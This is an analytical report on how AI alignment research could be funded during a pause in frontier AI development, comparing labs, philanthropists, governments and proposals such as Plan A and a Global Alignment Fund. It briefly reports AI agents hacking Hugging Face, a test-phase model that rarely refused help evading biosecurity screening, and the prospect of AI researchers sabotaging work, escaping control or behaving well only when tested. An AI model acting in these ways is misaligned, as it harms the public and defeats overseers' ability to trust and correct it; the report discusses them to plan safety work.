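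Studies of AI research in general support the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. The models chose similar topics but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that the researchers pursued. Compared with the papers, expert reviewers rated the AI proposals lowest on their chance of success. *rTaste* (2026) found that AI agents were worse at judging their own proposed experiments than at coming up with them.

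Bad judgment is especially dangerous in alignment because a mistake can go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, describes two ways the work could fail even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. They might not find a solution, but people would at least know that they had failed. Or they might produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other AI systems catch, and people would then trust an unsafe system.

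Resolution is betting on automation anyway, and plans to check AI-generated work with both theory and experiments. A result that passes both an attempted proof and a practical test is less likely to be wrong than one that passes only one. Resolution is still not confident that this will work in time. Automation makes experiments cheap to fund, but expert judgment remains scarce. A pause would help by giving people more time to check the results.

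### What money cannot buy without a lab's consent

Above all, an outside funder cannot buy access to unreleased models. In one part of the August experiment, Chen and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent raised the model's score on an automated test of the ten problems to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had been optimizing for that same test, so the result is weak evidence about alignment as a whole. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run the experiment without the company's permission, because the early version was never public.

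Labs do grant access when it suits them. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI also supplied versions with safeguards removed. SecureBio found that one early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then provided an updated version that refused every such request. The access was valuable, but OpenAI decided when it began and which versions SecureBio could test. OpenAI also brought in outside analysts to investigate how its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which allowed Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to help.

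Money for security can make a lab more willing to share its models. Resolution expects labs to refuse to give their best models to outsiders who lack strong security, and a large organization can spread the cost of security over many projects. But a lab might still be unable to share a model if it no longer had sole control over who could use it, for example because a government also had to agree.

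Outsiders can do a lot with open-weight models, which anyone can download, study and retrain. Chen and colleagues used them for most of their experiments, including one on a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases such models, offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on them (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). But some dangerous behavior may appear only in the most capable models, and the best open-weight models are months behind the leading labs' private ones. In a pause, researchers would particularly want to study the models that labs had trained but not released when the rules took effect.

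Donors also cannot make a lab use what their researchers discover. Resolution notes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how labs build frontier models. Its founders could have joined a lab, where they would have had easier access to models and seen more of how they are trained. They stayed outside partly because they think lab safety teams are pursuing too few ideas, and partly so they could sound the alarm if alignment proved too hard. The Counterfactual argues that every technical safety advance remains optional for labs until a law requires it. During a pause, a government could bar a lab from resuming training until it adopted the methods that outside researchers had shown to work.

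## Proposals for large public AI safety research programs

Resolution's grant is small compared with what the labs spend on safety research. Since 2024, scientists, lab employees and policy researchers have proposed public efforts that could reach that scale. Most of these proposals describe the research in far more detail than the funding.

### A third of AI research budgets

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Each company or agency would spend its own share, as the paper did not propose a central institution.

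A third of Anthropic's R&D spending, at its rate in the first half of 2026, would be about $6.5 billion a year. That is two to nine times the estimated cost of replacing the company's safety research.

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors wrote that governments must be prepared to halt development if a model showed worrying capabilities, though they did not ask for a pause. Their rule would work badly in a halt because it sets only the share of R&D spending that goes to safety. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year on R&D, including $7 billion on safety, and the government then bans capabilities research. The lab could cut its R&D budget to $3 billion, spend $1 billion of that on safety and still comply. A minimum based on the lab's revenue, or on its safety spending in the year before the halt, would prevent this.

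### The open letter from lab employees

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, published on July 28, 2026, has much more support inside the industry than any other proposal here. Its signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies.

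The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not say how much it should spend. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party's support, but did not want one now.

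The most obvious tools of this kind are for verification, such as ways to check whether a data center is training a new model or running an existing one. A government would need them to enforce a pause. But they do not make AI systems safer, so the US government could grant the signers' full request without replacing any of the labs' alignment research.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, which Larsen, Dean and four co-authors released in July 2026, describes the largest of these research efforts, with AI systems doing nearly all of the work.

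In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the plan by the blogger hardlyworking1, the whole world stops training new models, probably by allowing chips only to run existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes on the condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

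Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek then train better models under a ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause again, with AI systems at about the level of the most brilliant humans. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes billions of these systems working on alignment inside guarded data centers, where other AI systems watch everything they do. He expects them to do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. The plan allows about ten years for this, though in the scenario people trust the systems enough to hand over some control by 2040.

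The plan relies on AI control to keep the systems from escaping or doing much damage, but they might still do bad research on purpose. Alexander therefore wants the research to start with making the systems trustworthy enough to do the rest of it.

Hardlyworking1 likes Plan A but objects that it gives companies too little reason to do safety research, which could leave alignment underfunded. A lab that has to publish its algorithms cannot keep discoveries from its rivals, so it gains less from funding any research. This is the standard economic argument for funding research with taxes.

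From 2029 until training resumes, governments and philanthropists would have to fund alignment research from roughly their present incomes. Money becomes plentiful only later in the scenario, through growth produced by models that nobody has trained when the first pause begins. By 2033, the American government uses that growth to pay every citizen a dividend of $25,000 a year. For 340 million people, that comes to $8.5 trillion a year, more than a thousand times the high estimate for replacing the three leading labs' safety research.

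### Research under Plan S

Alignment research matters even more under Plan S because it is the main way to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once the field had spent years solving alignment problems and experts agreed that its methods worked. But in MIRI's summary of the draft treaty, none of the fifteen articles creates a fund for alignment research.

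The treaty does assign some research on verification. Its technical body would lead work on better ways to monitor chips, and the signatories would support it. The United States and China, as the first members of the executive council, would set the budget.

The draft also limits what anyone else could fund. It divides restricted research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and prohibited work, which they would ban. Signatories could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The technical body would keep a list of approved training techniques, and runs above 10²² operations could use only those. A foundation could pay for early tests of a new alignment method on small models, if the method was legal, but would need the body's approval before trying it on larger ones. Researchers could ask the body in advance whether a project was allowed.

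Scher and colleagues come closest to a funding plan when they discuss how to keep researchers away from banned work. As precedents, they cite the United States, which hired German rocket engineers and paid them well after the Second World War, and the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work after the Cold War. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the AI research they want to restrict. Paying 10,000 of them $500,000 each would cost $5 billion a year, which is less than the high estimate of $6.6 billion for replacing the three labs' safety research.

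A large public AI safety research program could supply staff for alignment research and give people a legal alternative to joining a secret project. These aims would sometimes conflict, because a government trying to prevent secret projects would want to employ the best capabilities researchers whether or not they were good at alignment.

### An international laboratory modeled on CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for an international AI laboratory. Its member states share the cost roughly in proportion to national income. Its annual budget of more than 1.2 billion Swiss francs is similar to the low estimate of $1.4 billion for replacing the three labs' safety research.

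Many CERN-style plans are for building frontier AI, with safety as one aim among several. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", roughly advanced countries other than the United States and China. It argues that these countries could build frontier models together, and that they need to do so to protect their sovereignty, economies and security. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in January 2025 that a European "CERN for AI" would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years, a tenth of which would pay for a lot of alignment research.

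Under Plan S, neither laboratory could train the models it was meant to build. But Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt. Governments could therefore set up such a laboratory during the halt, use it for alignment research, and let it train frontier models only once they agreed that this was safe.

A new laboratory would be slow to start. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European research laboratory in December 1949, governments signed CERN's convention in 1953, and its first accelerator began operating in 1957. An AI laboratory could rent existing data centers, which would save years of construction, but its members would still have to agree on a site, a budget and who could see the results.

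### The Global Alignment Fund

*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) gives the clearest costing of a public program devoted to alignment. Fox, who works at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, proposed a Global Alignment Fund in March 2025 for the 11 countries that had set up AI safety institutes or committed to doing so, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Germany and India. Each would contribute 1% of its government's R&D spending.

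Fox puts the countries' combined GDP at about $60 trillion and assumes that governments provide around 20% of national R&D spending. If total R&D averages 3% of GDP, the calculation is:

$60 trillion × 3% × 20% × 1% = $3.6 billion a year

This is about a hundred times the £27 million that UK AISI and its partners raised for the Alignment Project. It would cover the high estimate for Anthropic's replacement cost, or a little over half of the high estimate for all three labs.

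Fox expected the fund to increase global spending on alignment almost tenfold, from at most $400 million a year. That baseline is far out of date. Anthropic alone now probably spends more than that on safety research, though Fox might not count some of that work as alignment. If the labs stopped funding this research, his fund might only keep total spending near its present level.

About half the money would have to come from the United States, which accounts for nearly half of the countries' combined GDP and spends heavily on research. Without a US contribution, the fund would be closer to $1.8 billion.

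Fox designed the fund for a time when the public paid little attention to AI and costlier safety policies had no chance of being adopted, not for a pause. Governments could pool the money in a "CERN for AI Safety", fund projects separately, or offer companies tax credits for alignment research. Tax credits would be the weakest choice in a pause, because an ordinary credit is worth nothing to a company with no taxable profit, and labs would still have to choose to do the research.

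National proposals from 2025 and 2026, such as the American plans to expand CAISI, are much smaller and mostly concern testing. None of the prominent ones seems to include billions of dollars for alignment.

### Which sources of money would shrink?

Governments could fund a large program through general taxes, a special levy on AI companies, mandatory contributions from labs, or the proceeds of publicly owned shares. The table gives rough examples. All but the first row cover only Anthropic, using its recent revenue, the earlier estimates of its compute spending, and a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

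| Way of paying | Yearly amount before a pause | During a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of public R&D in 11 countries | $3.6 billion | Little direct change |
| 2% levy on revenue | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion if revenue halves |
| 10% levy on R&D compute | $1.0–2.4 billion | Close to zero if most R&D stops |
| A third of the R&D budget | $6.5 billion | Falls with the R&D budget |
| 25% of all compute | $6.3–10 billion in chip time | Depends on what chips may be used for |
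| Public 5% stake, selling a twentieth each year | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion after an 80% fall in the shares |

General taxation would be the most reliable source of funding during a pause, because a few billion dollars is a tiny part of what large governments spend. The main threat would be political, since a pause might cause a recession, and many other programs would then compete for the same money.

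A levy on AI companies could work if governments taxed the right thing. Taxing training compute would discourage the activity that worries people most, but would raise almost nothing once a halt began. Taxing sales would keep raising money as long as labs could serve customers. Taxing profits might raise little even now, because Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

Governments could also start collecting a levy before a pause. At current revenue, a 2% levy on Anthropic would raise about $4.9 billion in three years. If kept in cash or government bonds, the money would cover the low estimate for all three labs for about three and a half years.

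**Compulsory compute contributions** would use chips that labs already have. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might have to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to "transparent" safety research. Safety research now takes an estimated 2.4% to 6% of Anthropic's total compute, so the 25% minimum would raise that share to about four to ten times its current level.

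A company could try to meet the minimum by passing off capabilities research as safety research. Lifland and colleagues propose that auditors check whether the company has published all the code and results from the compute it counts toward the minimum, with limited exceptions, so that they don't have to judge which research is which. The company would gain little from hiding a capabilities project there, because its rivals could copy whatever it found. But they could do so during the slowdown too, and some safety results, such as new ways around a model's safeguards, are dangerous to publish.

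Gan's model gives some support to setting a minimum early. Among the rules he tested that give safety a constant share of compute, choosing one before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety research also makes models more capable.

In the same proposal, Lifland and colleagues suggest that, as a temporary first step in a full pause, governments could require companies to spend all their compute on running models for customers. This is easy to enforce, but it would create a serious problem by leaving labs no compute for safety experiments. Outside researchers could still buy access to the models as customers, but they could not retrain them or, without special permission, study their inner workings. A small exemption for audited safety research would solve this. Exempting 5% of Anthropic's compute would provide chip time worth $1.3 billion to $2.0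 billion a year.

Public equity stakes in AI labs are the worst match for a pause. Their value would fall with the labs' other shares, and the government would have to sell them at low prices. Owning them would also give the government a financial reason to oppose the pause. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal for AI companies to commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinary profits, would also be a less reliable source of money during a pause, since a company that has to stop improving its models is less likely to make such profits.

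### What happened when the NIH budget doubled?

A government could spend billions of dollars badly by increasing funding too fast. The best-known example is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Congress doubled its budget from $13.7 billion in fiscal year 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, an increase of about 15% a year. By 2007 the budget had grown only another 8%, to $29.2 billion, while the cost of doing research had risen about twice as much.

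In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown in NIH funding had created serious problems, especially for young researchers. NIH's figures for its main research grants, rounded here, show how competition changed.

| Fiscal year | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
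| 1998 | 24,000 | 7,500 | 31% |
| 2003 | 35,000 | 10,400 | 30% |
| 2006 | 46,000 | 9,100 | 20% |

Grants did not become easier to win even while the budget was doubling, because applications grew about as fast as awards. Universities had put up new buildings and hired researchers whose salaries depended on grants. Many of those researchers were ready to apply only after the budget had stopped growing. Rejected applicants also reapplied, which further increased the number of applications.

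Long grants made the slowdown worse. Suppose an agency's budget grows 15% a year and each of its grants pays out equally over four years. While the budget grows, the agency can fund new grants with the increase and with the money freed by grants that are ending. When the budget levels off, it has only the money from the ending grants, which it awarded when its budget was smaller, so new awards fall by 34% in one year.

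During the boom, NIH's standard stipend for a new postdoctoral researcher, a scientist who has finished a doctorate but usually has no permanent post, rose from $21,000 in 1998 to $34,200 in 2003. It rose only 8% over the next four years. The large increase was partly a deliberate correction of very low pay, so it was not simply waste.

The doubling of the NIH budget created many temporary jobs on senior scientists' grants but did little to help young scientists start their own laboratories. By the mid-2000s, researchers with a PhD were typically about 42 when they won their first major NIH grant, compared with about 36 in 1980. Freeman and Van Reenen recommended steadier budget growth. They also argued that a grant is an investment in the researcher's skills, so a funder choosing between equally good proposals should prefer the younger applicant.

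Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that a sudden increase in public R&D funding partly goes into higher pay for people who already work in the field, because most R&D money is spent on salaries and the number of trained scientists cannot grow quickly. He found that federal R&D spending significantly raised scientists' pay, particularly in fields related to defense, and concluded that ignoring this effect could make estimates of how well R&D policy works 30% to 50% too high.

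If a funder increases a field's payroll by 30% and average pay rises 10%, the field can employ only about 18% more people. Higher pay can attract more people over time, but training them takes years. Goolsbee also pointed out that companies without government support have to pay the higher salaries too, so public money can reduce private research.

### Would alignment repeat the NIH experience?

The effect of a $3.6 billion public fund would depend heavily on its timing. If governments created it today, they would have to outbid labs that are still growing, and much of the staff budget would go to higher salaries. If the labs had just cut their safety teams, the fund could hire experienced people without raising salaries. It would then replace money the field had recently absorbed, whereas Congress's doubling of NIH's budget added to existing funding for biomedical research.

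Goolsbee's effect is also weaker here because compute makes up most of the estimated cost of replacing Anthropic's safety research, and a pause could leave many chips idle. A large public buyer might still drive up the price of renting chips if the pause allowed safety research in only a few facilities.

The slowdown after 2003 is the more worrying precedent. A public alignment program might have to shrink when the pause ended, because labs would start hiring again and governments might consider the problem solved. It could also lose support after a few years in which nothing went wrong. The first group of young researchers would then finish their training just as the jobs disappeared. Governments could reduce this risk by holding back some money in the first years and promising a smaller but steady budget for a decade.

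### The case for a crash program

One argument for a crash program, a very fast and expensive effort to solve one problem, is that a pause might not last. *AI 2040* says that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another race. Alexander reports the *AI 2040* team's estimate that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors failed to find would need more than ten years to become decisive. If those estimates are right, research done in the twelfth year may come too late to matter, so it is reasonable to lose some of the money to higher pay in order to get results by the third year.

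A well-funded alignment program could go ahead despite uncertainty about methods by funding interpretability, debate, mathematical guarantees and AI control at the same time. The Manhattan Project did something similar during the Second World War, building plants for several ways of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would work best. Fox adds that failure would be useful, because if a major effort made no progress, governments would learn that alignment might be unsolvable and could plan accordingly.

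### The case against

The Manhattan Project's scientists knew what they were trying to make and could test whether it exploded, but alignment researchers have no comparable test. They want a superhuman system to pursue its developers' aims in situations that nobody has tried, and a system might pass every test because it has learned to behave well only when tested.

A crash program would be hard to manage because its leaders would have to show progress to keep their funding. That would tempt them to favor problems on which progress can be scored, like the ten that Anthropic's AI agents worked on. More money would then bring rapid progress on the measurable problems but might bring none on the most important ones.

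Pressure to finish could also distort the conditions for ending a pause. Scher and colleagues would look for a strong record of research and an established consensus that alignment methods work. That consensus would be weaker evidence if one program employed most of the experts and its sponsors lost money every month the pause continued. Scher and colleagues want a long pause partly so that people can be careful instead of rushing. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough.

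They also doubt that AI systems could make a short program sufficient, because early systems may be unable to solve the hardest alignment problems and more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. Plan A would use powerful systems but keep them under control, while Plan S would avoid creating them. Plan A would therefore spend most of its money on data centers and security, while Plan S would spend most of its money on people, over a much longer time.

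A crash program suits work on monitoring and security much better than work on aligning superhuman systems, which needs steadier money and more independent judges. Inspectors can test whether a monitoring device detects a forbidden training run by attempting one, and security experts can test a data center by trying to break into it. Alexander thinks the technology for monitoring data centers under Plan A would take one or two years to prepare, and philanthropists could speed it up now. He has recently recommended grants to organizations working on it.

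Fox's argument that failure would be informative holds only if the funders could recognize failure. To avoid mistaking failure for success, a program could pay separate teams to find errors in its results and bar its leaders from cutting those teams' budgets. A tenth of Fox's fund, $360 million a year, would pay for 720 people at $500,000 each, but finding that many people who could do the job well would probably take longer than raising the money.

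## How much each funder could pay under three pause scenarios

A large public program would take years to set up, so in the first months of a pause, safety research would depend on funders who could act quickly and still had money after the fall in AI share prices.

### The funders side by side

The table is based on valuations of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic and $850 billion for OpenAI. The range for Good Ventures comes from two estimates of its Anthropic stake.

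| Funder | Money | After an 80% fall in AI shares | Speed | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $15.6–22.1 billion | $9.5–10.8 billion | Two to six weeks for a large grant | Staff and rented chips |
| Jaan Tallinn | Unknown; gave $51 million in 2024 | Unknown | Months, with some early payments | Staff at small and medium-sized groups |
| Anthropic's founders | $120–150 billion pledged | $24–30 billion | Slow until lock-ups end | Staff, chips and access to Anthropic's models |
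| Anthropic's employees and the match | $75–105 billion | $15–21 billion | Slow until lock-ups end | Staff and chips |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | $15 billion | Unknown | Staff and chips, if Anthropic adds safety research to its aims |
| OpenAI Foundation | $221 billion | $44 billion | Slow while OpenAI is unlisted | Staff, chips and perhaps access to OpenAI's models |
| Future of Life Institute | At most $665 million from its largest gift | Little change | Months | Mostly advocacy |
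| Humanity AI | $100 million a year | Little change | Months | Mostly work on AI's social effects |
| British government | About $134 million a year for AISI from 2027 | No direct change | About seven months for new grants | Staff, testing and priority access to models |
| US government | $10 million a year for CAISI | No direct change | Ten months or more, but weeks for emergency money from Congress | Testing, supercomputers and access required by law |

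The richest donors hold nearly all their wealth in shares that they cannot easily sell yet. Good Ventures can pay out money much faster but has far less of it. Governments are the only large funders whose money does not depend on AI shares, but they act slowly unless something alarms them.

Selling the shares would not end the shortage of grantmakers. According to lukeprog, that shortage is already delaying most of the tens of billions of dollars that philanthropists hope to put into AI safety and governance within several years.

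Some of these funders could also help outside researchers get access to the labs' models. Anthropic's founders control the company and could grant this access, while the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and could press for the same.

### How a fall in AI shares reduces grants

An invented donor has $10 billion, 70% of it in AI shares, and gives away 10% of its assets each year. Its grants after a fall in AI shares are:

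grants = payout rate × assets × (1 − share in AI × fall in AI prices)

If AI shares fall by 80%, that is 10% × $10 billion × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), or $440 million. Its assets have shrunk to $4.4 billion. A donor with only 20% in AI shares does much better:

| Share in AI | Grants before | After a 50% fall | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $1 billion | $650 million | $440 million |
| 20% | $1 billion | $900 million | $840 million |

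Either donor could keep giving $1 billion a year after the 80% fall. The first would spend 23% of its remaining assets in the first year and, without investment returns, would run out of money in less than four and a half years. The second could continue for more than eight years.

The formula assumes that the donor's other investments hold their value. Cash would, but an ordinary stock fund probably would not.

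### Would a pause lower share prices?

Investors in AI companies are mostly paying for growth that has not happened yet. At its listing, Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). If investors want a 10% annual return, a company whose profits never grow needs $150 billion a year in profit to be worth $1.5 trillion. In October, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year.

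But a pause would also protect the products that labs already sell. A lab in a race has to keep releasing better models or lose customers to rivals. After a muted response to GPT-6.2, OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)). If nobody could release a better model, the leading lab would keep its customers for longer and could spend much less on research. Anthropic's R&D spending in the first half of 2026 equaled about 60% of its revenue.

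This protection depends on every developer pausing. If only American labs paused, Chinese developers would catch up within months and could sell similar models for less. Even in a worldwide pause, labs with equally good models might cut prices to win customers from one another. Chipmakers would get no protection, because they need labs to keep building data centers.

Two simple cases show what it would take for Anthropic's value to fall by half or by 80%:

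- Customers keep adopting the existing models. Anthropic earns $37.5 billion a year, 46% of its October revenue rate, and its profits grow 5% a year. It is worth $37.5 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $750 billion, half of $1.5 trillion.
- Sales stop growing. Anthropic earns $30 billion a year forever and is worth $300 billion, a fall of 80%.

Both cases are optimistic for a company that made an operating loss in the third quarter and has promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing. Protection from rivals could limit the decline, but it is unlikely to make up for the lost growth.

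### The autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply that autumn even though AI development had not been paused. Between October 6 and November 20, Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Investors doubted that AI spending could continue, credit was tightening, Nvidia's chief executive was caught up in a scandal, and voters had backed moratoriums on data centers. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) also cites fear of higher interest rates.

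The episode had so many other causes that it is poor evidence of how a pause would affect prices. It is more useful for judging how a fall in AI shares spreads to a donor's other investments.

If the two hypothetical donors' AI shares had moved with Nvidia and their other assets with the S&P 500, the assets of the donor with 70% in AI would have fallen from $10 billion to $6.3 billion, and those of the donor with 20% in AI from $10 billion to $8.1 billion. Nearly half of the second donor's loss would have come from its stock fund, which was meant to be safe.

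The S&P 500 fell about a quarter as much as Nvidia. If that ratio held when AI shares fell by 80%, the index would lose about 20%, and the two donors' grants would drop to $380 million and $680 million instead of $440 million and $840 million. A donor who wants protection from a pause therefore needs cash or government bonds as well as fewer AI shares.

On November 30 Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei called for legal limits on the whole industry. AI shares had fallen after his first essay on pacing in September, but Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the November announcement (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq rose 1.45% (EconoTimes 2026, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*). Three days later the company was worth almost $2.2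 trillion, according to ABC Bourse (2026, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*).

Anthropic's shares may have risen because investors thought that a six-week delay would cost the company little, or that limits on everyone would help the leader. But chip shares also rose that day, and there were rumors, which Anthropic did not confirm, that it had found a way to defeat encryption. The rise still suggests that a slowdown doesn't always hurt a lab's shares, though a six-week delay is very different from a halt of many years.

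### Three scenarios

The scenarios differ in how much safety research the labs stop funding. The baseline is the research at the three leading labs that would still matter without new models. Replacing it would cost an estimated $0.7 billion to $5.3 billion a year.

- **Labs keep selling and shift compute to safety.** AI share prices hold, and labs keep paying for their own safety research. The gap is about zero.
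- **The frontier is frozen and AI shares halve.** Labs may sell existing models but not train better ones. They drop half of the research, which leaves a gap of $0.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year.
- **Development halts and AI shares fall 80%.** Governments also restrict the best existing models, so labs lose revenue and drop all of the research. The gap is the full $0.7 billion to $5.3 billion.

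How much funders add would depend mostly on what they decide to do, so each has a minimum and a maximum:

| Funder | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | Keeps its payout rate, so research grants fall with its assets | Adds $1 billion a year for two years, then returns to its present level |
| Holders of Anthropic and OpenAI shares | Pay out 5% a year, of which 5% goes to technical safety research | Pay out 5% a year, of which 20% goes to technical safety research |
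| Governments | Add nothing | Move $0.8 billion from existing research budgets within a year, and have an international fund of $3.6 billion a year by the third |

The 20% is roughly the share of Good Ventures' current grants that goes to technical AI safety research. The new donors give nothing in the first month, a quarter of their eventual amount after one year and all of it after three years. The $0.8 billion is 2% of the British science department's research budget plus 5% of the US National Science Foundation's budget. The $3.6 billion is Fox's proposed Global Alignment Fund, which no government has adopted. Governments add nothing in the first scenario because the labs are still paying.

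These are the resulting yearly rates of extra funding:

| Scenario | Yearly gap | After one month | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs keep selling | About zero | $0–1.0 billion | $0.3–2.3 billion | $1.3–5.2 billion |
| Frontier frozen, AI shares halve | $0.4–2.7 billion | $0–1.0 billion | $0.1–2.5 billion | $0.5–6.2 billion |
| Development halts, AI shares fall 80% | $0.7–5.3 billion | $0–1.0 billion | $0–2.1 billion | $0.1–4.6 billion |

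The totals leave out Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Humanity AI, whose likely contributions are too small or too uncertain to change the totals much.

**If labs keep selling their products,** outside money has little safety spending to replace. Anthropic is already making a small shift toward safety work. Nolan reports that it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Donors would do better to fund work that labs neglect or that needs independence from them. Larsen and Dean recommend that labs publish their use of compute every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. Funders could use these reports to find neglected work.

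**If the frontier is frozen,** the maximum funding after one year would almost cover the high estimate of the gap. At the minimum funding, donors would cover only a quarter of the low estimate. By the third year, even if AI share prices had not recovered, the new donors could close the gap without governments if they cared about safety research nearly as much as Good Ventures does.

**If development halts,** Good Ventures is the only large funder that could help within a month. If it kept its current payout rate, its grants for technical research would eventually fall from about $450 million a year to between $220 million and $270 million, widening the funding gap. If it gave as much as it could and kept up its other giving, it would have only $0.9 billion to $2.2 billion left after three years, before investment returns. It could therefore provide money until other funders stepped in, but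 it could not pay for a long halt.

In the third year of a halt, governments would provide $3.6 billion of the $4.6 billion maximum. Without the international fund, the new donors would supply about $1 billion, enough to cover the low estimate but less than a fifth of the high one.

The first month may be easier than these figures suggest, because the urgent task would be to keep research teams together. If the three labs employ 400 to 1,200 safety researchers in total, supporting them for six months at a nonprofit's cost of $500,000 per researcher per year would require $100 million to $300 million. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone. It could award a similar sum in a few large grants, though it would have little time to assess the teams before choosing them.

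An agreement with the labs to provide their idle chips for free would help more than any single donor. In a full halt, it would shrink the funding gap to between $0.1 billion and $1.4 billion a year. Good Ventures could cover most of that for the first two years.

### Mission hedging

Some donors might keep AI shares as a form of mission hedging. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) presents the first formal model of this strategy. For example, when more people smoke, tobacco companies earn more and a foundation that fights lung cancer has more work to do. If the foundation owns more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would, it has more money at those times.

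In Roth Tran's model, a foundation first chooses its investments. Then something happens that changes both their value and the amount of harmful activity in the world, and the foundation spends what it has on reducing the harm. Let *V* be the good that one extra dollar would do, and *r*ⱼ and *r*ₖ the returns on two assets. For each dollar of its endowment, moving a small part from asset *k* to asset *j* changes the expected good at a rate of:

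E[*V*] × E[*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ] + Cov(*V*, *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ)

The first term reflects the ordinary investing principle that it is better to own the asset with the higher expected return. The second term, the covariance, is positive if asset *j* does relatively well when a dollar does more good. A foundation might then prefer *j* even if its expected return is somewhat lower.

Roth Tran gives two reasons why a dollar might do more good when there is more harm. The damage may get worse at an increasing rate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or a program may remove a fixed fraction of the harm. An advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps more people if there are more smokers.

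For AI, the sign of the covariance depends on whether money does more good in a race or in a pause. Suppose the two are equally likely over the next two years:

| | Race | Pause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in AI shares becomes | $2.0 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $1 billion in bonds becomes | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

On average, the AI shares do 27% more good than the bonds if a dollar does twice as much good in a race as in a pause, and 27% less if the reverse is true.

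A ban on cigarettes would ruin the lung cancer foundation's tobacco shares, but it would also leave fewer smokers to help. A halt to AI development might ruin a donor's AI shares without reducing the need for alignment research, in which case the hedge would fail. Researchers would still have to learn how to make more capable models safe before the halt ended, and the labs might have stopped paying for that work.

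Supporters of mission hedging can reply that money may matter less during a pause. Nobody would be building more dangerous models, so delaying safety research by a year would do less harm than it would during a race. Governments that had agreed to a pause would also be more willing to fund the research. If the catastrophe would happen during a race, donors should want most of their money to be available then.

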